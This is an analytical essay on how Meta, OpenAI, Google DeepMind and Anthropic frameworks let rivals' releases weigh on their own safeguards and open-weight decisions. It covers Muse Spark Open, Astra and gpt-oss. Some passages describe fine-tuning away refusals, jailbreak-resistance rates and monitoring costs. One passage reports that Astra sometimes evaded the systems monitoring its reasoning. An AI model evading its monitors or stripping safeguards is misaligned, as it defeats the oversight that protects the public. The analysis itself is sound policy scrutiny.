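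Meta also designs its chemical and biological evaluations to detect whether a release could lead to "a material increase" in risk, but it doesn't state the baseline for that increase. An assessor who included a rival's equivalent model in the baseline could conclude that Meta's model adds no material risk. The availability of other models would then still influence the assessment, even though Meta had removed it from the threshold.

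The main cyber tests leave less room for this. Meta starts with simple hacking challenges, each involving one target with minimal defences. It rates a model moderate or lower if the model solves fewer than 75 per cent of the challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each challenge. A model that does better is provisionally high-risk, and Meta will not deploy it before completing harder tests. Results that would confirm the rating include a complete break-in to a realistic company network without setting off an alarm, or a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software. A rival's release doesn't change any of these results, but it could affect the provision about bottlenecks, since a step that an open model already automates may no longer be a bottleneck.

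Meta uses other developers' models more openly when it chooses a "reference class" of comparable models, both its own and external ones. In 2025 it used the class to track a new model's progress and decide which evaluations and mitigations that model might need. It now also evaluates the class and includes the results in its preparedness reports as "comparative context". When it assesses the remaining risk, it considers evaluations and reported incidents from other relevant models. None of this requires Meta to be more lenient, and a serious incident involving a similar model would be a reason for more caution. But decision-makers could use the reference class results to argue that Meta's model adds little risk, and no rule prevents this.

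Meta has removed the provision about copying safeguards from models of the same class. Instead, it may re-evaluate mitigations "as frontier risks and industry practices evolve", which could mean tightening or relaxing them. A model's risk must still be no higher than moderate before release.

### Meta's case for weighing benefits

Meta argues in both versions that benefits to society are the reason for developing advanced AI, so a release decision should consider them alongside the risks. It admits that it cannot measure the benefits well. Benefits and risks appear gradually and on different timescales, the value of scientific research is hard to quantify, and even when a gain is financial, its importance to society is partly a matter of judgement. Meta also argues that considering benefits encourages developers to choose mitigations that reduce a danger while keeping the model useful.

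Meta argues for open weights partly on the grounds that outsiders can inspect and test a model they can download. Zuckerberg also makes a political argument in *The Future is for Everyone*, where he describes the balance of power as the foundation of safety and rejects the idea that an extreme concentration of power is the only safe path.

In the 2025 framework, benefits counted for models below the critical threshold. A rival's release could therefore have both moved a Meta model below that threshold and allowed Meta to weigh the benefits of releasing it. Williams and colleagues also suggested that Meta might accept weaker mitigations because of a model's benefits, and that competitors that compare themselves with Meta might then weaken their own.

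A consistent comparison would discount the benefits as well as the risks. If a second open model adds little danger because attackers already have an equivalent, it also adds little benefit for researchers who can download that equivalent. Meta could reply that a second supplier brings competition, or that some users cannot or will not use a Chinese model. Those benefits are real, but smaller than those of giving people a capability for the first time.

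Version 2 keeps the general argument but no longer ties it to models below the critical level. Its deployment conditions make no exception for a high-risk model with large benefits.

### Safeguards that survive further training

Meta tests mitigations against the attackers it expects for each form of release. For a hosted model, these are people who can send requests and try to get around its refusals. For open weights, Meta adds "adversaries capable of modifying model behavior through continued training". Before an open release, it also trains the model in the dangerous subject area to estimate the most attackers could get out of it.

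This condition is demanding for a high-risk model, because several of the protections Meta lists against cyber misuse, such as rate limits and identity controls, work only on a hosted service. Meta would need a safeguard, or a way of removing the dangerous capability, that an attacker could not easily undo with further training. Otherwise, only models that remain at moderate risk after Meta's own attempts to make them dangerous would qualify for open release. A rival's equivalent model wouldn't help Meta meet this condition, because it concerns what an attacker can make of Meta's own weights.

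Much depends on how strictly Meta applies it. As an illustration, Meta gives its acceptance criteria for BioTIER, a test of whether a model refuses requests that could help someone develop biological weapons. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time, and at least 40 per cent under a typical range of adversarial attacks. A model could therefore pass even if it answered 60 per cent of requests unsafely under attack, and someone who has the weights can keep trying unobserved. Meta may raise the figures for riskier deployments, but it sets no separate figure for open weights and doesn't specify whether the attacks include fine-tuning.

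### Muse Spark Open

Meta did not face this problem in its first reports under version 2. In the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta covered the use of its Muse Spark model within Meta AI, its assistant, and found the remaining risk acceptable. In the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, the company found that a variant that coordinates several agents stayed at the same risk levels.

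The next model, Muse Spark 1.1, was more dangerous. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published on 9 July, it reached the high threshold before mitigation, though not for loss of control. Meta concluded that several layers of mitigation had reduced the risk to moderate or lower, and released the model.

Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, reported the release as a change of direction. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as version 1.2 of Muse Spark. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, considered it the strongest American open model by some margin but still behind the best Chinese open models, which were already available.

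The 2025 framework would therefore not have covered Muse Spark Open under either of its definitions of frontier AI. Version 2 almost certainly covers it, though perhaps not because of the computing threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, or small piece of text. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters at a time, so its training would need about 400 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, far more than developers have usually reported. Muse Spark Open was also not Meta's newest model. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 by early September without saying whether it would open the weights. But Muse Spark 1.1 had already reached the high threshold before mitigation, and version 2 covers any later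 model that is likely to be at least as advanced.

Meta reported in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model met the release thresholds in its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". That name is newer than version 2, and the announcement does not describe any changes, so Meta may have applied different wording from version 2's. Meta did not cite the stronger Chinese models in the announcement to justify the release.

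If version 2's conditions applied, Meta had to show either that the model stayed at moderate risk after training for dangerous tasks or that its safeguards withstood such training. The announcement mentions additional safety training and "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", but no test in which attackers retrain the model. It also recommends software for further training, which PyTorch says supports both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Given the earlier result for Muse Spark 1.1, the open model belongs at the high level if version 1.2 is at least as capable and users can train its safeguards away.

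Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon". Version 2 calls for a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment" and for a prompt update when a model moves from closed deployment to open release. Neither provision requires Meta to publish the report before the weights. If outside experts find a serious fault in the full report, people will already have downloaded the model.

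## Clauses that lower safeguards or security after a rival's release

Under its first framework, Meta took other models into account when judging how dangerous its own model was. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have provisions that apply later, once a company has accepted that its model is dangerous and must decide how much protection it needs. These are usually competitor clauses, which let a developer lower its safeguards after a rival has acted without comparable ones. How such a clause applies to an open release depends on its exact wording. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have already changed their wording, and OpenAI may do so soon.

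### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's clause is section 4.3 of the *Preparedness Framework*, "Marginal risk", which the company added in version 2 in April 2025. Williams and colleagues found no similar clause in the first version, from 2023. The clause applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability, in an area that OpenAI tracks, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's own. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires "in that capability area". A rival's poorly safeguarded cyber model would therefore not justify weaker safeguards against biological weapons.

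The rival's model does not change how OpenAI classifies its own, so a model that was High before the rival's release is still High afterwards. This holds at least for novices' use of biological and chemical weapons, where OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021. OpenAI argues that its safeguards would achieve less, because the rival could raise the risk everywhere and "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards".

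The trigger in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is broader than the company's summary of it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied version 2, mentions only a developer that "releases" a high-risk system. Under the framework itself, a rival that trained such a system and kept it in-house would also count, although OpenAI would struggle to confirm that it had done so.

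Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI must judge that the change would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". The framework sets a very high threshold for severe harm, so a rise in ordinary ransomware attacks would not count against the change. OpenAI gives no figure for a meaningful increase. Its Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders, recommends which safeguards to require, and senior management decides. A board committee oversees the decision, which does not need approval from anyone outside the company.

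OpenAI must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, but it sets no deadline and does not promise to name the rival or describe the safeguards it is giving up. To avoid what it calls "a race to the bottom on safety", it must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support its claim that they are.

Rigorous confirmation would be difficult if the rival's model were closed. Developers have trouble telling whether even their own models have crossed a threshold. Williams and colleagues cite Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released under stricter safeguards while still unsure whether the model required them. A rival's published results may be incomplete or exaggerated, and some of its safeguards may not be visible from outside. Companies occasionally test each other's models, but a rival that neglects safety seems less likely to cooperate.

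Most of these obstacles don't apply to an open-weight rival. OpenAI could download Zhipu's GLM-5.3, run its own cyber tests and measure how long the model's refusals withstand attempts to bypass them. Open-weight releases, which cannot be undone, are therefore the easiest to cite under section 4.3. OpenAI would still have to decide whether the model was High. That threshold concerns automated operations against "reasonably hardened targets", and it is unclear whether GLM-5.3's partial success in Irregular's tests would meet it.

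### Published weights under the same conditions

OpenAI says that releasing a model's weights can make an earlier assessment out of date. It also expects its testers to fine-tune a model before an open release, because attackers will do the same. Suppose a model reaches High after that fine-tuning, and a rival has already published an equally capable one. Section 4.3 would help OpenAI publish its model only if the company could relax both its safeguards against misuse and the security controls that protect the weights.

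The section may not cover security, because it refers only to "safeguards", a word that OpenAI uses inconsistently. Section 4.4 uses the word to include "safety and security controls", while section 4.2 lists safeguards and security controls separately. If safeguards don't include security controls, the security requirement stays in force whatever a rival does, which rules out an open release.

On the broad reading, OpenAI could relax security too, but it would still have to be more protective than the rival. If the rival offers its model only as a hosted service, publishing weights will almost always be less protective, since even a careless host can ban an account or withdraw the model. If the rival's model is itself open, anyone with the skill can train away its refusals, so OpenAI's safeguards would have to be harder to remove. A stricter licence would not achieve this, nor would refusal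 training that an attacker could undo just as easily. OpenAI would need safeguards that survive modification, such as removing the dangerous knowledge so thoroughly that restoring it would take an attacker far more effort than using the rival's model.

The rest of OpenAI's framework makes it hard to argue that OpenAI only has to be more protective on the day of release, before anyone has modified either model. OpenAI measures capability by what an attacker with the expected level of access could get out of a model, and it sets a test of effectiveness for each safeguard. It would be odd for OpenAI to account for a determined attacker when it measures danger but not when it measures protection.

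Section 4.3 could therefore permit only a narrow set of open releases, those whose safeguards outlast the rival's but fall short of OpenAI's ordinary High standard. OpenAI would not need the clause for a release that met that standard.

It is much more permissive for a hosted model. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 per cent of harmful requests, while a rival's open model stops none once an attacker has retrained it. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 20 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI might well conclude that the rival's model had already created most of the risk.

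### Other models in OpenAI's ordinary decisions

OpenAI can also take a rival's model into account without using section 4.3. Section 4.2 lists what the Safety Advisory Group considers when it decides whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of a deployment. The list includes the model's capability, the threat, the safeguards and "the baseline risk from other deployments". The group estimates this baseline by reviewing other companies' deployed models that have crossed OpenAI's thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards.

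Under section 4.3, OpenAI openly lowers the standard. Under section 4.2, the standard nominally stays the same, but a rival's release can make weaker safeguards seem sufficient to meet it. Section 4.2 does not require the group to confirm the rival's capabilities rigorously, keep OpenAI's safeguards stronger than the rival's, or announce separately that the comparison affected its decision.

The vague word "sufficiently" adds to the problem. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". If the group had to show that fewer than one attacker in a hundred could get past the safeguards, a rival's release would not change the result. Without such a number, the baseline can change the outcome of a close decision.

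OpenAI does not say whether the baseline should make it more or less cautious, and a dangerous baseline could be a reason for more caution. The company promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it may redact or summarise what it discloses about results and safeguards. Readers might therefore learn that a comparison with a rival had decided the matter, but only if OpenAI explained its decision fully enough.

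OpenAI's examples of protection against malicious users are refusals that resist attack, monitoring of use, and limiting access to trusted people. Hardly any of this would work once a model's weights were published, so OpenAI would have little to assess except the baseline of what rivals had already released. A strict reader would object that OpenAI requires safeguards to minimise the risk, and that a rival's model is not a safeguard. OpenAI has not had to settle this for its gpt-oss open-weight models, because it judged them to be below its High capability threshold even after adversarial training.

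### Astra and the planned rewrite

OpenAI had no Critical model in April 2025, so section 4.3 could then be relevant only to High safeguards. That changed on 1 September 2026, when the company designated Astra its first Critical model, in cybersecurity.

Version 2 contains no standard for Critical safeguards, so it is hard to tell what OpenAI would be adjusting at this level. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified a standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it then designated Astra under the existing framework and set out the necessary protections in an announcement. It wanted safeguards against malicious users, as well as safeguards against unauthorised actions by the model that would apply both during development and after release. If a rival released a Critical model with few protections, OpenAI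 could invoke section 4.3, but outsiders would have no standard in the framework for measuring the reduction.

OpenAI justified Astra's release by arguing that the model's own safeguards were sufficient, not by pointing to a rival. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen those safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI planned to limit access for advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, also reported that Astra sometimes evaded the systems that monitor its reasoning when researchers pushed it to.

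Such protections are expensive. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of that used to run the monitored models. A competitor that did without monitoring would avoid this expense, which would give a company under commercial pressure a reason to consider invoking its competitor clause.

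In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, a change that Constantin reported as a rewrite. OpenAI wants the new version to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, but did not say whether it will keep section 4.3. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its new practices. No finished replacement seems to have appeared by early December, so the April 2025 text is the latest known wording.

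OpenAI's other framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, has no counterpart to section 4.3. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model without further mitigation if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. Both frameworks apply at once, so a model covered by both would still have to meet this condition if OpenAI lowered its safeguards under section 4.3. The condition can still depend partly on rivals, because OpenAI decides what is acceptable and may draw on "insights from other deployed models" when it analyses risk.

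### Google DeepMind's security levels

Google DeepMind's first framework, published in 2024, contained no comparison with rivals. In version 2, published in February 2025, the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether organisations across the field adopted similar ones. Read literally, this made almost all of the framework conditional on what other companies did.

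Version 3.0, of September 2025, no longer had that sentence but had a narrower provision on security. According to Williams and colleagues, Google DeepMind may adjust a model's security level if the model lacks "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security".

Security levels determine how well the company must protect its weights from theft. A high level is therefore a direct obstacle to publishing the weights, and a clause that lowers the level can remove that obstacle.

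A good argument for the provision is that a thief gains very little by stealing a model no better than one available for download, while protecting weights from skilled attackers costs money that the company could spend on other defences. The argument is stronger for lowering security than for weakening refusals or monitoring, which affect everyone who uses the hosted model and not just thieves.

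An open-weight model has no weight security, so it always has "weaker security" than any model Google DeepMind keeps private. The clause then depends only on whether the two models' capabilities are meaningfully different. The quoted wording does not require Google DeepMind to stay ahead of the rival on security, as OpenAI must on safeguards. If Google DeepMind judged one of its models to be roughly equal to GLM-5.3, it could lower that model's security level substantially.

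"Publicly available" is also ambiguous. It could refer only to models that people can download, or also to models that they can use through a hosted service. On the wider reading, Google DeepMind could cite a closed rival with lax security, even though an attacker would still have to break in to get the rival's weights. Outsiders would also struggle to check such a comparison, because companies keep many of their security measures confidential.

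A lower security level alone does not permit Google DeepMind to publish a model's weights. The company would still have to deal with misuse of the released model, without the monitoring and access controls available on its own services. The September 2025 provision reportedly also allows an adjustment where the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks. This benefits test does not depend on a rival and would work more like Meta's proposal to weigh benefits when deciding on a release.

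Relaxing security can have the same result as publishing the weights, even if Google DeepMind never intends to publish them. If thieves copy the weights and pass them on, the company cannot recall them, and it may learn too late that its model was more capable than the model it had been compared with.

The company may have revised this wording by the summer of 2026, when the Future of Life Institute counted it among companies with new or updated frameworks.

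### Anthropic's competitor commitments

Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The policy gave the example of "a clearly bad actor" scaling up its AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could also help with the defence. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with government authorities.

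Anthropic made the exception much wider in October 2024 and kept it in the May 2025 version. It now applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The rival no longer had to be malicious, and catastrophe no longer had to be imminent. In such a case Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the ground that the added risk would be "small". If it did, it would also press for US regulation to bring the total risk down to an acceptable level.

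Both versions required safeguards by default and allowed exceptions based on a rival's conduct. Anthropic replaced that default in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, explains that the earlier policy committed the company to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

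How much these clauses matter depends on the capability. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections whatever its rivals do. These protections include access controls, security measures and classifiers that guard against dangerous requests. Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet its own recommendation for the whole industry at this level.

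The gap between Anthropic's own plan and what it recommends for developers is wider for a model that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that the model would not make any user or thief, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan consists of ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of internal AI development, alignment assessments, better internal red-teaming, and risk reports that outside experts review. Anthropic expects to lead the industry in these practices but does not unilaterally guarantee how safe the result will be.

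Rivals' releases have less effect on the thresholds themselves. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic compares its model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so a rival's release would not move a new Anthropic model below that threshold. It could still affect what Anthropic decides to do next.

### What became of the pause

Appendix A of the policy, "Commitments Related to Competitors", still contains a commitment to delay development. It applies if Anthropic has developed, or will very soon develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument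 that catastrophic risk is contained.

The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A rival can therefore end it by catching up, whether or not the rival has good safeguards. Anthropic describes the appendix as a way to stay in line with its recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. But if several companies are close together and one is careless, Anthropic has no firm commitment to pause, though it writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover.

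Under the 2024 wording, Anthropic's safeguards stayed in place if it could not establish what a rival had done. Under Appendix A, Anthropic has a duty to delay only when it has clear evidence of its lead, so without that evidence the duty does not apply. The company expects that it will often lack enough information to tell whether a scenario applies, and promises to use its best judgement in those cases.

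Anthropic's main argument is that one careful company pausing alone would not make the world safe, because if others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found no safety framework that openly gave competitive disadvantage as a reason for lowering safeguards. Anthropic's framework now comes close to doing so, though it presents the disadvantage as a loss to safety as well as to the company.

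Supporters of the change think the old commitment was less firm than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary from the day version 3.0 was released, argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not match them. That is true, but the explicit exception in 2023 was for an extreme emergency, not ordinary competition. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI says it would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it will not keep. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding adequate countermeasures.

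The countermeasures in Anthropic's case are mostly about disclosure. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it analyses the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to what other developers' models already do. Suppose Anthropic finds that systems like its own impose a high level of risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by its small share of that risk. It must then also report:

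- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors, as far as it knows
- how the comparison affected its assessment
- any benefits of keeping its models available or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, in addition to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The trust, an oversight body that elects most of the board, can also request an outside review, which may be public or private.

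Anthropic's clause has stricter procedural requirements than OpenAI's section 4.3, where the only ones are a public acknowledgement and some supporting information. But OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, must also show that the overall risk will stay about the same and keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's.

These provisions cover safeguards and pausing, not the publication of weights, and Anthropic's recommendations assume that a developer protects dangerous models against theft. A company that used Anthropic's reasoning to defend an open release would be extending it beyond what it supports, because Anthropic argues that a developer that stops may lose its influence over safety, and a developer can keep working at the frontier without publishing its weights.

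### Whether anyone has used these clauses

No company is publicly known to have invoked its clause. The lack of an announcement from OpenAI is some evidence that it has not used section 4.3, since the company would have to acknowledge an adjustment. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it was preparing for, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, had "not yet arisen".

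For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the lack of an announcement is weaker evidence that the clause has not been used. Under section 4.2, OpenAI's advisers can give weight to a rival's model without a separate announcement, and Google DeepMind's provision, as Williams and colleagues quote it, does not require the company to disclose an adjustment.

Anthropic's experience also suggests that a company may never need to invoke its clause. Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment by rewriting its policy, in anticipation of what rivals might do. The Seoul commitments allow such a change if the company explains it publicly.

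| Provision | Trigger | Conditions | Disclosure duty | Effect on an open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, section 4.3, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation; no meaningful increase in overall severe risk; safeguards still more protective than the rival's | Acknowledge the adjustment and share supporting information | Very limited: safeguards would have to survive modification better than an open rival's |
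| OpenAI, section 4.2, April 2025 | Other companies have deployed models that cross OpenAI's thresholds | Safeguards must still "sufficiently minimize" severe risk | No separate duty; general promise to publish reasoning for major deployments | Possible if OpenAI lets the baseline make up for missing safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, security provision, September 2025 | Public models with similar capabilities have weaker security | None in the quoted wording | None in the quoted wording | Can remove the weight-security obstacle, but not concerns about misuse |
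| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | The added risk would be small; Anthropic presses for US regulation | Public case for regulation | Not a policy on publishing weights |
| Anthropic, marginal-risk argument, version 3.4, July 2026 | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic relies partly on its small share of it | Board and trust approval if the argument plays a major role | Comparison with competitors, its role in the decision, benefits and advocacy | Not a policy on publishing weights |
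| Anthropic, commitment to delay, version 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model; the duty ends with the lead | Strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | General risk reports | Not a policy on publishing weights |

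## An open release argued partly by comparison: OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI cited rivals' models in its public case for gpt-oss, though it has not announced any use of its competitor clause. The two open-weight models, released on 5 August 2025, were its first open language models in about five years. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion parameters but runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. In July, OpenAI had delayed the release to do more safety testing, according to Transformer.

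OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) makes the absolute argument that gpt-oss-120b stayed below the High threshold of the company's Preparedness Framework even after OpenAI deliberately trained it for harmful tasks. It also makes the marginal argument that releasing the model would not significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

### Estimating the worst case

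Testing gpt-oss only as released would have missed what it could do without its refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore made harmful versions of the model, which OpenAI kept private. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Such an attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further.

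The team first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The team then trained one version to do better at biology and another at hacking, with the same methods OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. It left out AI self-improvement, the third category in the framework, because gpt-oss was not close to High in that category and extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

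The result is probably too high for a novice working alone, since some of the training data took expertise to assemble, but it could be too low for a more capable misuser. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their data was limited, that their tools were fairly simple, and that they did not repeat the earlier stage of training, from which OpenAI had filtered hazardous material. OpenAI also left some actors out of the exercise. METR (2025), which reviewed the method, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights.

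### Biology

OpenAI compared the biology version with human experts, with its own closed model o3, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the difficult steps in making a weapon, such as finding out why a laboratory procedure had failed.

| Test | Expert score used for comparison | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the open models |
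|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions about creating a biological threat | About 20%; gpt-oss exceeded it | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80%; no model exceeded it | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, on errors in published procedures | 54%; every model fell short | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench, on errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4%; every model fell short | Worse | Significantly better than all three |

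The absolute argument depended heavily on o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so a model weaker than o3 should be below High too. In four further tests run by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about as well as o3 on average.

That inference depends on how far o3 was below the High threshold, and the margin was small. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations. The exception was ProtocolQA, so both models stayed below High largely because they were weak at correcting laboratory procedures. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with OpenAI's biology evaluations, but estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that gpt-oss would in hindsight count as High. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that estimate in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*. Greenblatt still thought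 the release would make the world safer on balance.

OpenAI was more cautious about its closed models that summer. It had treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July, and it did the same with the reasoning version of GPT-5, which came out two days after gpt-oss. It described the GPT-5 decision as precautionary and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. GPT-5 was the more capable model, so the difference in treatment doesn't prove a double standard. But a High rating would almost certainly have kept the gpt-oss weights private, while OpenAI could still release GPT-5 as a hosted model with more safeguards.

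### Cybersecurity

The cyber results were further from the threshold. OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles solved by breaking into a program or system to retrieve hidden text. On the professional-level set, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3. OpenAI also built five simulated networks in which a model had to carry out an attack from start to finish, and no model completed any of these attacks without help.

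Wallace and colleagues also asked whether repeated attempts could make up for lack of skill. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but on a live system so many failures would probably attract attention.

Extra training in hacking barely helped, because most of the failures had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged how long commands would take, misused its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. Developers reduce these general weaknesses with each generation of models, whether or not they care about cyberattacks. The result was therefore reassuring about gpt-oss in August 2025, but much less so about open models released a year later, such as GLM-5.3.

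OpenAI had no human baseline for these tests and used o3 as its only comparison. It made no marginal argument about cyberattacks, so its case for release in this area relied entirely on the absolute argument.

### A baseline that moved during the assessment

For biology, OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. It added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 after they came out partway through the process.

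On SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than the DeepSeek model, even when the DeepSeek model could browse the web. SecureBio finished its analysis before the two newer models appeared. OpenAI then ran its own comparisons and concluded that the newer models were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The marginal argument therefore came to depend on models that did not exist when the assessment began, and on OpenAI's own measurements. A company that expects its rivals to release a model soon can strengthen this kind of argument by waiting.

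OpenAI's two documents also differ on how close the rivals were. In the introduction to the model card, the company wrote that on most evaluations at least one unmodified open model came near the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues, who tested a nearly finished version, found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model. The rivals were at or near the level of gpt-oss on most tests only when compared with the ordinary version, without web browsing. The researchers concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

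Wallace and colleagues expected most of the differences in set-up between the models to favour gpt-oss. OpenAI did not train the Chinese models for harm, although a misuser could, so it underestimated what people could already get from them. Correcting this would probably make gpt-oss's contribution look smaller, while accounting for differences in cost would tend to make it look larger. Mowshowitz notes that Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, which makes it much harder to run than gpt-oss, and thought that one of OpenAI's biology charts showed a potentially substantial jump. Wallace and colleagues concede that they counted only test scores, and that how easy a model is to run or retrain could also affect its marginal risk.

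### What the reviewers examined

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI had also asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. In response, OpenAI trained the model further on correcting laboratory procedures, where it was weakest, and added a test whose questions had never been online.

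METR alone made 17 recommendations. It counted eight that OpenAI adopted, while OpenAI counted nine. Their more important disagreement was about the threshold for rating a model as High. METR had asked for clear criteria and considered this request only partly met. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them or explain how it had set them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss scored below certain experts on certain tests, but not how far it was from the threshold for a High rating.

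OpenAI rejected a reviewer's suggestion to measure what a person could achieve by using closed models and turning to an open one whenever the closed models refused. This would have been a more realistic test of marginal risk, because an actual misuser doesn't have to choose a single model. OpenAI answered that its closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions, so the test would reveal little. That is a fair objection to running it on those questions, but it also means that OpenAI's tests could not show how much gpt-oss adds for someone whose real requests the closed models would refuse.

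OpenAI limited METR's review to suggestions about dangerous capabilities and tests that the company could carry out within 14 working days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, and reports that its conclusions did not change. In *Transformer*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel objected that OpenAI had measured gpt-oss against a baseline that kept changing and had decided without external oversight. The review answers part of that criticism, since outsiders improved the method, but OpenAI alone made the decision.

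### Which argument carried the decision

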